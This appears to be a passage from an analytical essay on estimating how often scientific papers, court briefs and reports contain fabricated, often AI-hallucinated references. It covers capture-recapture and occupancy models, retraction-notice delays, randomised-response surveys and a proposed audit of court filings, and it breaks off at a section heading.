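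Ecologists have to estimate how many ponds contain a species of frog when a surveyor can easily visit a pond and fail to hear one. They visit each pond several times and fit an occupancy model. For documents, let *ψ* be the share with a fabrication, *K* the number of independent checks on each document, and *p* the chance that a single check finds the fabrication. The probability that a particular set of *x* checks finds it and the others don't, for *x* of at least 1, is

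*ψ* × *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*K* − *x*).

A document that no check flags may contain a fabrication that every check missed, or it may be clean:

*ψ* × (1 − *p*)^*K* + (1 − *ψ*).

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the documents, and the estimates are the values of *ψ* and *p* that maximize it. With a single check, the two expressions reduce to *ψp* and 1 − *ψp*. The data then determine only *ψp*, so frequent fabrication with poor detection looks the same as rare fabrication with good detection. Repeating the checks makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

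Suppose three people independently check 2,000 papers. Forty-three papers get a flag from only one person, 29 from two people, and six from all three. Together they have found 78 affected papers, or 3.9% of those checked. Under the model, these counts imply that each person has about a 40% chance of finding a fabrication, so all three will miss about 22% of the affected papers. The estimated total is therefore 100 affected papers, or 5%.

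The basic model assumes no false alarms. If each person wrongly flagged 1% of the clean papers, about 56 more papers would have a single flag. The model would count these as fabrications that two of the three people had missed, and its estimate would rise from 100 to about 230. Running the same program three times instead makes the estimate too low, because the program will tend to miss the same fabrications each time. Capture-recapture uses the same kind of data and has the same weaknesses, but an occupancy model makes it easier to include other information, for example by letting *ψ* depend on signs of AI writing and *p* on the length of the reference list.

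Peer review already provides repeated checks, since several reviewers usually read the same paper before seeing each other's comments. An analyst could count how many of them mention a fake reference. But if each of four reviewers has only a 2% chance of noticing, about 75 of 1,000 affected papers will be caught by exactly one reviewer and only about two papers by two reviewers, and an estimate that depends on two papers is almost worthless. The method would work much better if a conference paid three people to check the references in a few thousand submissions.

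Many violations get only one inspection. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed detection-controlled estimation for such cases in 1990 and applied the approach to tax returns and nuclear power plants. It uses one equation for the chance that somebody commits a violation and another for the chance that an inspector detects it:

chance of a caught violation = *F*(*xβ*) × *G*(*zγ*).

Here *x* stands for characteristics that affect whether people commit violations, *z* for those that affect detection, and *β* and *γ* for the sizes of the effects. *F* and *G* convert these effects into the probability of a violation and the probability that it is detected. The probability that a case has no detected violation is 1 − *F* × *G*, because the case may have no violation or the inspector may have missed one.

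The estimate is most convincing when something affects the chance of detection but not the chance of a violation, such as which inspector gets the case. Suppose a journal randomly assigns manuscripts to two editors, and one finds fake references in 3% of them while the other finds them in 0.5%. The two editors receive similar manuscripts, so the difference must come from how they check. At least 3% of manuscripts therefore contain fake references, and the second editor catches at most a sixth of those.

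The comparison doesn't show how many fabrications the better editor misses. The true rate is 3% if she catches them all and 6% if she catches half. Feinstein's method can produce a single figure, but that figure depends partly on the assumed shapes of *F* and *G*, which nobody can check without finding the fabrications that were missed.

### A sudden rise in scrutiny

A shock that makes detection much more likely can provide the missing information. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors in 2002, and regulators, journalists and investors looked at those companies with unusual suspicion. Some of the frauds uncovered had begun before the collapse, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

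Let *π* be the share of companies committing fraud, *p*₀ the detection probability in normal times and *p*₁ the detection probability under suspicion. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, the share caught is *p*₁ × *π* among Andersen's clients and *p*₀ × *π* among the others. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown *π*:

*p*₀ / *p*₁ = share caught among other companies / share caught among Andersen's clients.

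Since *p*₁ cannot be more than 1, *p*₀ cannot be higher than the ratio. Dyck and colleagues conclude that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large US public companies are committing securities fraud in a given year. If the heavier scrutiny also missed some frauds, the share that comes to light is lower and the share of companies committing fraud is higher. The researchers found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse than similar companies from before the collapse. If Andersen did attract dishonest clients, the ratio is too low and the estimated share of hidden frauds is too high.

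A conference or court could create a comparable shock by suddenly checking every citation in documents it has already received. ICLR came close when it announced its enforcement measures on 19 November, after reviewers had read the submissions (ICLR, 2025). Authors knew the rules on AI use from an earlier post, but they could no longer change their submissions in response to the new check.

To estimate the chance that reviewers notice fabrications in an affected submission, ICLR would need to publish how many submissions had confirmed fabrications and in how many of those a reviewer had already pointed one out. If it confirmed 500 and reviewers had noticed 40 of them, the chance would be about 8%. If tests with planted references then showed that the new check catches 80% of affected submissions, the total number affected would be about 625. The 8% would be too high if reviewers and the check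 both tend to find the crudest fabrications.

ACL had a similar opportunity in 2026 to measure how often fabrications are caught. Its reviewers spotted non-existent references in many submissions, which the conference rejected. A final check then found more than 100 accepted papers that also had them. The two groups aren't comparable, because the reviewers read all the submissions while the final check covered only accepted papers. ACL could make them comparable by running the same check on the rejected submissions.

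IOP Publishing is a good candidate for measuring this in journals, as it now uses Grounded AI's program to screen submissions to all its own journals. If IOP ran the program on manuscripts it received in the year before the screening began and confirmed the flags by hand, it could count how many of the manuscripts with fabrications its editors had caught at the time. A court could likewise check every citation in last year's briefs and compare the results with the fabrications that judges or opponents had pointed out.

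The stricter check has to cover documents that people submitted before they knew about it. If authors expect it, some will remove their fake references, and the check will find fewer. The old detection probability will then seem higher than it was, and the estimate of past hidden fabrications will be too low. A publisher could measure this deterrent effect by introducing the check at different journals on randomly chosen dates, announcing it in advance at only half of them, and comparing what it finds in the two groups in the first month.

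## What retractions, corrections and self-reports can show

When a publisher retracts or corrects a paper, it normally posts a public notice with a reason. Counting these notices is much cheaper than auditing references, but each one comes at the end of a chain of events. Someone has to notice the fabricated reference and report it. The publisher then has to investigate, decide to act, and mention the reference in the notice. The share of papers with such a notice is therefore

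prevalence × chance that someone notices × chance of a report × chance that the publisher acts × chance that the notice gives the reason,

where each chance applies only to papers that got past the step before.

Suppose readers spot fabricated references in 20% of affected papers and report half of those, publishers act on 60% of the reports, and 70% of the resulting notices mention the references. An analyst could then identify 42 of every 1,000 affected papers from their notices. If readers became twice as likely to spot the references, that number would rise to 84, even though the number of fabrications hadn't changed.

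### From a suspicious reader to a notice

People often notice a fake reference only because they want to read the cited work. Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, became suspicious when a colleague could not find two recent articles cited in a paper on bowel surgery. She checked the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles. Of the paper's 14 references, 12 did not exist, according to Retraction Watch.

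Scholars named in fake references may never find out. In March, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to six scholars whom a retracted article had falsely cited. One of them, Sarah Richardson of Harvard, told Retraction Watch that she suspects most hallucinated citations are never discovered (*Above and beyond*, 2026).

Reporting a fabricated reference doesn't always lead to a correction or retraction. In *The Committee on Publication Ethics* (2026), Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher, describes three fake references in a 2024 article on gamification in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*. Google Scholar lists the article as cited 449 times. He says he told the publisher, Wiley, in February 2026, and that the association behind the journal had still taken no action in December.

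Investigations can also take a long time. Howard Bauchner, a former editor of *JAMA*, explains in a Boston University article that authors may dispute the allegations, repeatedly ask for extensions or not reply at all, and that journals don't routinely set deadlines.

Three cases with known dates moved fairly quickly:

| Publication | Published | Notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental paper with the invented *Nature* article | January 2026 | Correction, March 2026 | About 2 months |
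| Editorial in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | May 2026 | Retraction, 12 November 2026 | About 6 months |
| *Journal of Medical Ethics* paper on AI in the drug industry | September 2025 | Retraction, 28 May 2026 | About 8 months |

Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reported in September that a journal's two editors and deputy editor had written an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors for details and retracted the editorial when their answers did not resolve the concerns, according to *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026).

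A high school student wrote the medical ethics paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student for AI, peer review manipulation* (2026). The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites both manipulated peer review and references that don't exist, so it doesn't show whether the journal would have retracted the paper for the references alone. The same journal retracted another paper with fake references in July, after an article in a different journal, *Bioethics*, had exposed it, according to Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026).

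A notice may also not mention an article's references. In May 2026, the British Educational Research Association announced the retraction of 19 articles for manipulated peer review. Vainker had publicly flagged many of them as probably AI-written, but the association told Times Higher Education that it had uncovered the problem independently (*Retractions 'must be the start of AI slop clean-up', says critic*, 2026). A count based on the stated reason will miss any of the 19 articles that cite nonexistent works.

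### What the Retraction Watch Database records

The Retraction Watch Database is the largest collection of these notices. It had just over 18,000 retractions when it opened in October 2018 (Taylor, *Retraction Watch Launches Its Database of Papers*) and more than 66,000 by 22 August 2026 (Popular Epistemology, 2026). The total was above 68,000 in a later edition of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*.

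Nobody can search it for fabricated references alone. Retraction Watch assigns each retraction one or more standard reasons, and two of them are relevant:

- **Concerns/Issues about Referencing/Attributions** covers any dispute about citations. It includes fabricated references, but also "reference stacking" and citations of work with a correction.
- **Computer-Aided Content or Computer-Generated Content** covers material from ChatGPT, but also from older programs such as SCIgen, which assembles nonsense papers at random.

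Selecting entries with both reasons doesn't solve the problem, because a paper may contain AI-written text and have an unrelated citation dispute. The order of the reasons doesn't help, since Retraction Watch lists them alphabetically. Trends are also unreliable because Retraction Watch broadened the second reason, previously called "Randomly Generated Content", in February 2025. An analyst would have to read the notices one by one. CIDRAP reports that the *Lancet* team wants research-integrity databases to give fabricated references their own category.

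### What the 98% figure means

In February 2026, the *Lancet* team searched the Retraction Watch Database and other sources for the 2,810 papers its program had flagged. Retraction Watch reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of them. Topaz gave ThePrint a figure of 98.4%, which means publishers had acted on about 45 papers.

By February, publishers had acted on fabricated references in at most 1.6% of the 2,810 papers. The true share may be lower, because some of the 45 notices may have concerned something else. But we can infer almost nothing from this figure about how often people had noticed fake references. It would be the same if readers had spotted them in half of the papers and told nobody, or told publishers that were still investigating.

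The team may have missed some corrections. In May, Retraction Watch added a warning to its user guide that its database is not meant to cover corrections comprehensively, and it recommends another source for them. This probably matters little here, because even if the team had missed as many notices as it found, 96.8% of the papers would still have had none.

The age of the papers matters more. The audit's yearly rates imply that about three quarters of the affected papers appeared in 2025 or early 2026, so they were at most 413 days old. Saqr (2026), in *Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions*, examined 3,974 retractions and found that the median retraction came 672 days after publication and only a quarter came within 449 days. Few notices should therefore have appeared by February, even if publishers eventually act on many of the flagged papers.

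### Correcting for delay

Counts of retractions and corrections for recent years will rise, because many notices have yet to appear. In *Research misconduct and medical journals*, Bauchner mentions a retraction rate that rose from 1999 to 2019 and then declined, but cautions that too little time may have passed to judge the latest years.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease cases that doctors report late. They divide the number reported so far by the share they would expect to have by then. For retractions,

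eventual notices = notices so far / *F*(*a*),

where *F*(*a*) is the share of all eventual notices that appear by the time papers reach age *a*. The next table applies this at the end of 2026. All of its numbers are invented, including the delay curve in the third column.

| Year of publication | Notices so far | Share expected by now | Estimated eventual notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 | 75% | 40 |
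| 2024 | 60 | 60% | 100 |
| 2025 | 75 | 30% | 250 |
| 2026 | 20 | 5% | 400 |

The raw counts peak in 2025, but the corrected counts keep rising. The 2026 estimate is by far the least certain. Chance variation in the 20 notices alone could put it anywhere from about 240 to 620, and it would be 667 if the expected share were 3% instead of 5%.

An analyst has to estimate the delay curve from past retractions. Saqr reports a median delay of about 600 days for AI-driven retractions, compared with more than 1,300 days in the US and Japan, where problems with images and data are more common. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so a paper written with it could have been at most 1,127 days old at the end of 2025, too recent for a 1,300-day delay. The slow retractions of such papers are still to come, and a curve fitted only to the quick ones would make the correction too small.

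The curve also shifts when publishers start using screening tools. Suppose 400 papers from 2026 will eventually get a notice, and a new tool raises the share that get one by the end of that year from 5% to 20%. Dividing the resulting 80 notices by the old 5% gives an estimate of 1,600, four times the true number. Bulk retractions have a similar effect, because one investigation of a special issue can produce dozens of notices on the same day.

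Even with a perfect curve, the correction accounts only for papers that will eventually get a notice. If publishers act on one affected paper in ten, the 40 notices for 2023 correspond to 400 affected papers, 360 of which will never enter the data.

### The dispute over retraction

The number of retractions also depends on whether publishers think a fabricated reference warrants one. Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, a former editor of *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue in a commentary published with the *Lancet* letter that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. They write that authors are responsible for the whole paper and that retractions might make other authors check their references.

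David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how the paper uses the reference. Topaz agrees. In a review or a bibliometric study, the cited works can be the data, and Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that inventing them is data fabrication and therefore misconduct. Naddaf and Quill report that Hosseini would still require a public correction for a fake reference that is incidental to the paper.

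Much of the disagreement is about whether a fake reference is evidence against the rest of the paper. Even an incidental one is strong evidence if it shows that the authors didn't read what they cite, but it is much weaker evidence if a translation tool garbled the reference list. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors have documented such accidents and shown that the rest of the paper is sound, but that fake references more often reflect broader problems. This supports investigating every affected paper, but not retracting them all automatically.

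The number of retractions depends heavily on which policy publishers choose. Under Bauchner and Rivara's rule, all 2,810 papers flagged in the *Lancet* audit would be retracted if the flags were correct. If publishers instead retracted only papers with at least three fabricated references, a crude proxy for references that matter, they would retract 246 and correct the other 2,564. The same fabrications would thus produce about 11 times as many retractions under the first policy as under the second. Because the Retraction Watch Database covers corrections incompletely, a shift from retractions to corrections could look like a decline in fabrication.

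### Asking the authors

Surveys collect researchers' own reports of misconduct, so they don't depend on a paper being corrected or retracted. Daniele Fanelli pooled earlier surveys in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009). About 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once, while about 14% reported that colleagues had falsified results. Some respondents may well have hidden their own misconduct, but the gap doesn't measure how many did, because several respondents can have the same colleague in mind.

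The closest recent figure for references comes from Xu and colleagues' survey, in which 41.5% of respondents admitted to pasting them in unchecked. With only 94 respondents, the 95% interval runs from 32% to 52%, and many of the references they paste probably come from Google Scholar instead of a chatbot.

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, makes it safer to admit something embarrassing. Each respondent privately uses a random device, such as a spinner, to select one of two statements:

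- "I have submitted a chatbot's references without checking them" (with probability *q*)
- "I have never submitted a chatbot's references without checking them" (with probability 1 − *q*)

The respondent answers "true" or "false" without revealing which statement came up, so no answer incriminates anyone. If a share *π* of respondents have done it, the share who answer "true" is

*y* = *q* × *π* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *π*)

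and therefore

*π* = (*y* + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula for a test whose sensitivity and specificity both equal *q*. The survey deliberately adds errors at a known rate, and the analyst corrects the estimate for them. If *q* is 0.75 and 30% of people answer "true", the estimate is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 10%.

With 1,000 respondents, the added noise raises the margin of error from 1.9 percentage points for a direct question to 5.7, and matching the direct question's precision would take about nine times as many people. Measuring a behaviour with a true rate of 1% to within half a percentage point would take about 117,000 respondents. The estimate is also accurate only if people follow the instructions. If 5% answer "false" whatever the spinner shows, the estimate falls from 10% to 7%.

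Gopalakrishna and colleagues used randomised response in a 2022 survey of researchers in the Netherlands to estimate that 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years. This is about twice the rate Fanelli found for whole careers, which suggests that researchers admit more when their answers are private, although the countries, dates and questions also differ.

People can't report fabrications they never noticed, even when their answers are private. Before Cabanac's report on the dental paper, its authors could have sincerely answered that it contained none.

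Surveys are more useful when they ask authors about habits they are aware of, such as citing a chatbot's references without checking them, and combine the answers with measured error rates. Naddaf and Quill cite an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references, almost 20% of them fabricated. Suppose a survey finds that 5% of papers contain ten unchecked references from a chatbot. If each reference independently has a 20% chance of being fabricated, 89% of those papers, or about 4.5% of all papers, will contain at least one fabrication. If the chance is 1%, only about 0.5% of all papers will. The survey would therefore also have to ask which tool each author used, and when.

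## Court filings: known cases, missing denominators and a possible audit

Journals publish a notice when they retract or correct a paper, but courts have no similar practice for briefs. If a brief cites an invented case, the public usually finds out only if a judge mentions it in a written decision. Trackers collect those decisions, but nobody appears to have published an audit of a random sample of briefs.

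### How a fabricated case becomes known

A fabricated citation is discovered only when someone looks up the case and can't find it. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal, the other side complained of numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations and blamed AI. The Nebraska Supreme Court struck the brief and dismissed the appeal in March 2026. Sometimes the court finds the fakes itself, as in a Delaware case covered by Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The lawyers filed that brief in 2025, and the court imposed sanctions in November 2026.

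Opposing lawyers don't always check the citations in a brief. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, in which about half the cases in a brief did not exist or came from a different court than the brief claimed. At the hearing, the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. In another case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court refused to award legal fees to a party whose opponent had filed a brief with invented citations, because that party should have caught them.

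Even when an opponent notices a fabrication, the judge may never hear of it. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, an article by the legal software company Clio, describes a lawyer who privately warned her opponent about invented citations in his brief. He threatened her with sanctions, then refiled the brief about a week later with the citations corrected and no explanation. Settlements also hide fabrications, because a judge who never has to rule on a motion has little reason to look up the cases it cites. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), a study of US federal courts, settlements account for about 23% of recent self-represented cases that ended within six months.

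The largest number of unrecorded cases is probably in state trial courts, which handle nearly all US cases but rarely publish their orders. Of the 50 newest entries in an early May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 46 came from US courts: 34 from federal courts, 12 from state appeal courts and none from state trial courts.

### What the largest database counts

Damien Charlotin's database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details. In October, the legal AI company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 US cases among 2,184, or about two thirds.

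The database covers cases in which a court found or implied that a filing contained hallucinated material. It excludes those in which only an opponent alleged this, although Charlotin makes some exceptions at his discretion. The decision must also do more than mention the use of AI in passing. The hallucinated material doesn't have to be an invented case, and six of the 50 entries from May list only false quotations or misdescribed cases.

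The number of new cases seems to be falling, which Charlotin largely credits to better AI models and tools, but recent quarters are incomplete because he keeps finding older decisions. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. These total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database had only 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so Charlotin must since have added about 230 older ones, or a third more. If the third-quarter count also grew by a third, it would reach about 500, more than the current count for any quarter.

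Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right, but a list of written decisions isn't enough to establish that.

### Who gets caught

Most people caught in the US represent themselves. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, downloaded the US entries in October 2025 and found 160 cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers. Clio later put the self-represented share at more than 60%.

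Pfefferkorn then examined the 114 lawyers' cases, which involved 129 firms and government offices. Half of these firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side filed the faulty document in 56% of the cases and the defendant's side in 31%.

These figures cover only the lawyers who were caught, so they don't show that small firms fabricate more. If small firms file 90% of all briefs, their share of the cases is what one would expect. Their opponents may also be more likely to check, for example when a solo lawyer sues a company with a large legal team. Detections also cluster. Judges criticized one family lawyer in four cases within 30 days, possibly because the first discovery prompted others to check.

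The known cases involve both general chatbots and tools built for legal work, although Clio, which sells AI tools for lawyers, says the lawyers who get caught used general chatbots. A tool is named in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. Of those 34, 18 involve ChatGPT, six involve Westlaw's AI tools and three involve those of LexisNexis. A tool is named in only four of the 50 entries from May, and three of those four involve a legal research product.

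### When nobody knows whether AI was involved

In 42 of those 50 entries, the database lists the AI tool as "Implied". Inferring AI use is usually reasonable, since lawyers rarely invented cases before chatbots, but it can be wrong.

In *State v. Smith*, for example, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them properly. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief, but could not explain where the cases came from. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, referred her to its disciplinary counsel, and did not decide whether AI was responsible.

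A tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 AI incidents, with generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's rules exclude judgments that don't establish where a false citation came from.

The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI played no part. She could have written every sentence herself and copied the citations from a web page or an older brief that a chatbot had helped to write. *Smith* clearly belongs in a count of fabricated references, but nobody can say whether it belongs in a count of AI fabrications. Counting only cases in which a court identified the source would exclude *Smith* and many cases in which AI was almost certainly responsible.

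### One in 41,000

Clio compares 955 documented US cases with the roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023 that are listed in Docket Alarm, a commercial database. That is about one in 41,000, or 0.002%, which the company calls "extraordinarily rare".

Clio warns that the 955 include only hallucinations that somebody caught, and that the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. A bigger problem is that most of the 40 million probably contain no brief that cites a case. State courts receive about 15 million civil cases a year, many of them debt collections and evictions, according to *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases in California. In the rest, the creditor files a complaint and the court can enter judgment without anyone arguing about the law.

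Clio's other figure also suggests that many of the 40 million cases contain no brief that cites case law. The cases contain about 200 million filings, or five each on average, including routine paperwork. If 5% of the cases contain such a brief, there is one documented hallucination for every 2,100 of those cases, which is 20 times the rate for all 40 million.

About 90% of the decisions in the database at the end of 2025 were from that year, so including the many cases filed in 2023 and 2024 lowers the average.

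### A better denominator

Official counts exist for cases but not for briefs. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports 12.5 million civil filings in state courts in 2023, up from 11.3 million in 2022, but these totals have the same problem as Clio's.

Federal courts allow a fairer comparison, because they hear few routine debt cases and publish more of their decisions. People representing themselves filed 41,490 federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, or 16.8% of the total, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. That implies a total of about 247,000, excluding prisoners' cases.

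Charlotin's database has 1,273 cases from the first nine months of 2026. If 68% are American and 74% of those are federal, as the October and May figures suggest, federal judges are documenting about 860 a year. That is one for every 290 federal civil cases, a rate about 140 times Clio's.

The rate also depends heavily on who files. Self-represented litigants were responsible for 20 of the 34 federal entries from May. At that proportion, there is one entry for every 80 or so cases they file, compared with one for every 580 filed by lawyers. The comparison is rough because the 34 entries cover only two weeks and include a few criminal or prisoner cases that the filing count leaves out. Part of the sevenfold gap may reflect differences in detection, since judges have to give self-represented litigants' filings extra attention, as Shah and Levy explain.

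### Estimating the total from its parts

Another approach is to ignore the caught cases and multiply estimates of what has to happen for an invented case to reach a court:

affected briefs = briefs filed × share drafted with AI × chance that an AI draft contains at least one invented case × share filed without checking.

**Briefs filed.** Shah and Levy found an average of about 23 docket entries in the first six months of a federal civil case in 2025. Many are orders and scheduling notices. If one entry in ten is a brief that cites cases, 247,000 cases produce roughly 500,000 briefs a year. Older cases add more. Liu and colleagues note that 633,000 federal civil cases were pending in 2025.

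**Share drafted with AI.** Shah and Levy ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 200 randomly chosen federal complaints from each year since 2019. It flagged 18% of those from early 2026, or between 13% and 24% allowing for the small sample. The true share may be higher, because the complaints came from a volunteer-filled archive in which self-represented litigants are underrepresented.

AI drafting may be more common in state courts than in federal courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California. Among self-represented litigants there, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, compared with about a third for lawyers, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). *The New Pro Se* (2026) looked for stylistic signs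 of AI, such as uniform sentence length, in self-represented federal complaints. It found a much smaller net increase of 13.9% in complaints that did not use a standard form.

These measurements depend on the detector. The Stanford team could make one detector flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints by changing its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. The first objection is weaker against Shah and Levy, whose detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. However, they could not measure how much AI text it missed. All these studies examined complaints, which mainly set out facts and often cite no cases, so the results may not show how often people use AI to find case law for briefs.

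Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT and looked up the citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name belonged to a different case. The hallucination rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

The models produced over 8,000 citations, or about 11 per document. If each has an independent 6.57% chance of being invented, the chance that a document contains at least one is

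1 − (1 − 0.0657)^11 ≈ 53%.

At GPT-4o's best rate, 13% of documents would contain at least one invented citation. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because invented citations tend to cluster. GPT-5.1's rate implies 0.72 invented citations per document, so if each affected document had two, only 36% of documents would have any. The prompts also imitated filings in which courts had already found hallucinations, so ordinary briefs might have lower rates.

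GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test for newer models. Even legal research tools that retrieve real cases hallucinate, at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those rates can't replace the 6.57% because they measure the share of answers with an error, including real cases that don't support the answer.

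**Share filed without checking.** Nobody has measured this, so the figures in the table are guesses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civil briefs citing cases, per year | 250,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share drafted with AI | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Chance of at least one invented case | 5% | 53% | 74% |
| Share filed without checking | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Briefs with an invented case, per year | 60 | 10,600 | 104,000 |

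The low column assumes that a model invents 0.5% of citations, and the high column uses GPT-5.1's rate with 20 citations per brief. The results differ by a factor of more than 1,500, although no single input varies by more than a factor of 15.

The total can't be as low as 60, the bottom of this range, because about 700 of the roughly 860 federal cases documented each year involve fabricated material. About one affected brief in 15 ends up in Charlotin's database in the middle scenario, and about one in 150 does in the high scenario.

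Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the people who use AI most may check least. Suppose self-represented litigants file 17% of the 500,000 briefs, draft half of them with AI and leave 60% of those drafts unchecked. Lawyers file the rest, draft 15% of them with AI and leave 5% of those drafts unchecked. If each unchecked AI draft has a 53% chance of containing an invented case, the two groups together file about 15,200 affected briefs. Multiplying the average rates across all briefs gives about 8,000. Estimates should therefore treat the two groups separately.

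### Is the problem worse in law than in science?

Zhao and colleagues expect fabrication to be more common and harder to find in legal filings than in science. It is reasonable to expect it to be more common, because many filers have no legal training and no subscription to a legal database, and nobody reviews a brief before it is filed. In the middle scenario, 2.1% of briefs contain an invented case, close to the minimum of 1.6% that the *Nature* analysis found for scientific publications in 2025. But the legal figure could easily be several times higher or lower, so this comparison can't show whether fabrication is more common in legal filings.

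It is more doubtful that legal fabrications are harder to find. A litigant who reports a fake citation may win the case, as happened in *Prososki*, while a scientist who reports one gains little. But the litigant's incentive is strong only if they have the time and database access to check. It is weak when neither side has a lawyer, and absent when a defendant never responds. In *Perez-Castillo* and *Noland*, even parties with lawyers failed to check.

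An opponent's scrutiny also mainly reduces how many fabrications stay hidden after filing, though it can deter some people from filing unchecked citations. Invented citations are probably more common in self-represented litigants' briefs than in scientific papers, and people probably catch a larger share of them in contested cases. The evidence on lawyers' briefs is too thin to say whether they contain invented citations more or less often than papers do.

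### How to audit court filings

Filevine, a legal software company, has done the closest thing to an audit so far. It narrowed 1,314 potential cases to 68 federal filings by lawyers whom courts had already sanctioned or admonished. Its program examined 2,073 citations and verified 61.8%. Because every filing was already known to be faulty, the test can't be used to estimate how common such filings are.

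An auditor could select motions, oppositions and replies at random from federal docket entries and buy the documents. Docket entries list every filing, and Shah and Levy obtained complete feeds of them for 54 of the 94 federal district courts. The volunteer archive they used for complaints would be a poor source for a random sample, since people may be more likely to upload documents from newsworthy cases. For state courts, the auditor could choose counties at random and ask the clerks for access.

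The sample should treat briefs by lawyers and briefs by self-represented litigants separately in federal trial courts, state trial courts and appeal courts, which makes six strata. With 1,500 briefs in each stratum, the auditor could measure a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point. A further 1,500 briefs from before 2022 would provide a baseline.

The baseline is necessary because lawyers made citation errors long before chatbots. One of the older briefs that Liu and colleagues used to test AI checkers cited "216 F.3d 659" when the correct volume was 276. A program looking up that citation would find a different case or none, as it might with one a chatbot invented. Reviewers should therefore try obvious corrections before calling a citation fabricated. With a baseline, the auditor also wouldn't have to decide whether AI was responsible in each case like *Smith*.

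A program would first look up every citation in CourtListener and check that the case name matches the volume and page. Law librarians would then search for any unmatched citations in Westlaw and Lexis, and finally in the records of the court that supposedly decided the case. The librarians should not know who filed the brief or when. Finding a case mentioned in a real opinion shouldn't count as a match, because judges quote invented citations when they criticise them.

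If each brief has 20 citations and the program fails to match 5% of them, the librarians would have to look up about 10,500 citations. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,750 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Current checking programs still miss some fabrications, so the librarians should also check a random sample of the matched citations.

The auditor should choose briefs that are at least a year old and read the rest of the docket for each one that contains an invented case. This would show whether the opponent objected, whether the lawyer quietly filed a corrected version, and whether the judge wrote about it. Suppose the audit finds 60 briefs with an invented case in the federal strata. Suppose also that, after weighting, 20% of such briefs had an invented case that someone noticed, and 7% were in Charlotin's database. His roughly 700 federal cases a year would then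 imply about 10,000 affected briefs a year.

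## Reports, and fabrications that are not references

Auditors can sample court filings from a docket, but there is no equivalent list of reports by governments, consultancies and international bodies. Some are scattered across thousands of websites, and clients keep many others private. Most of what the public knows about fabrications in reports comes from a few exposed cases.

### Four exposed reports

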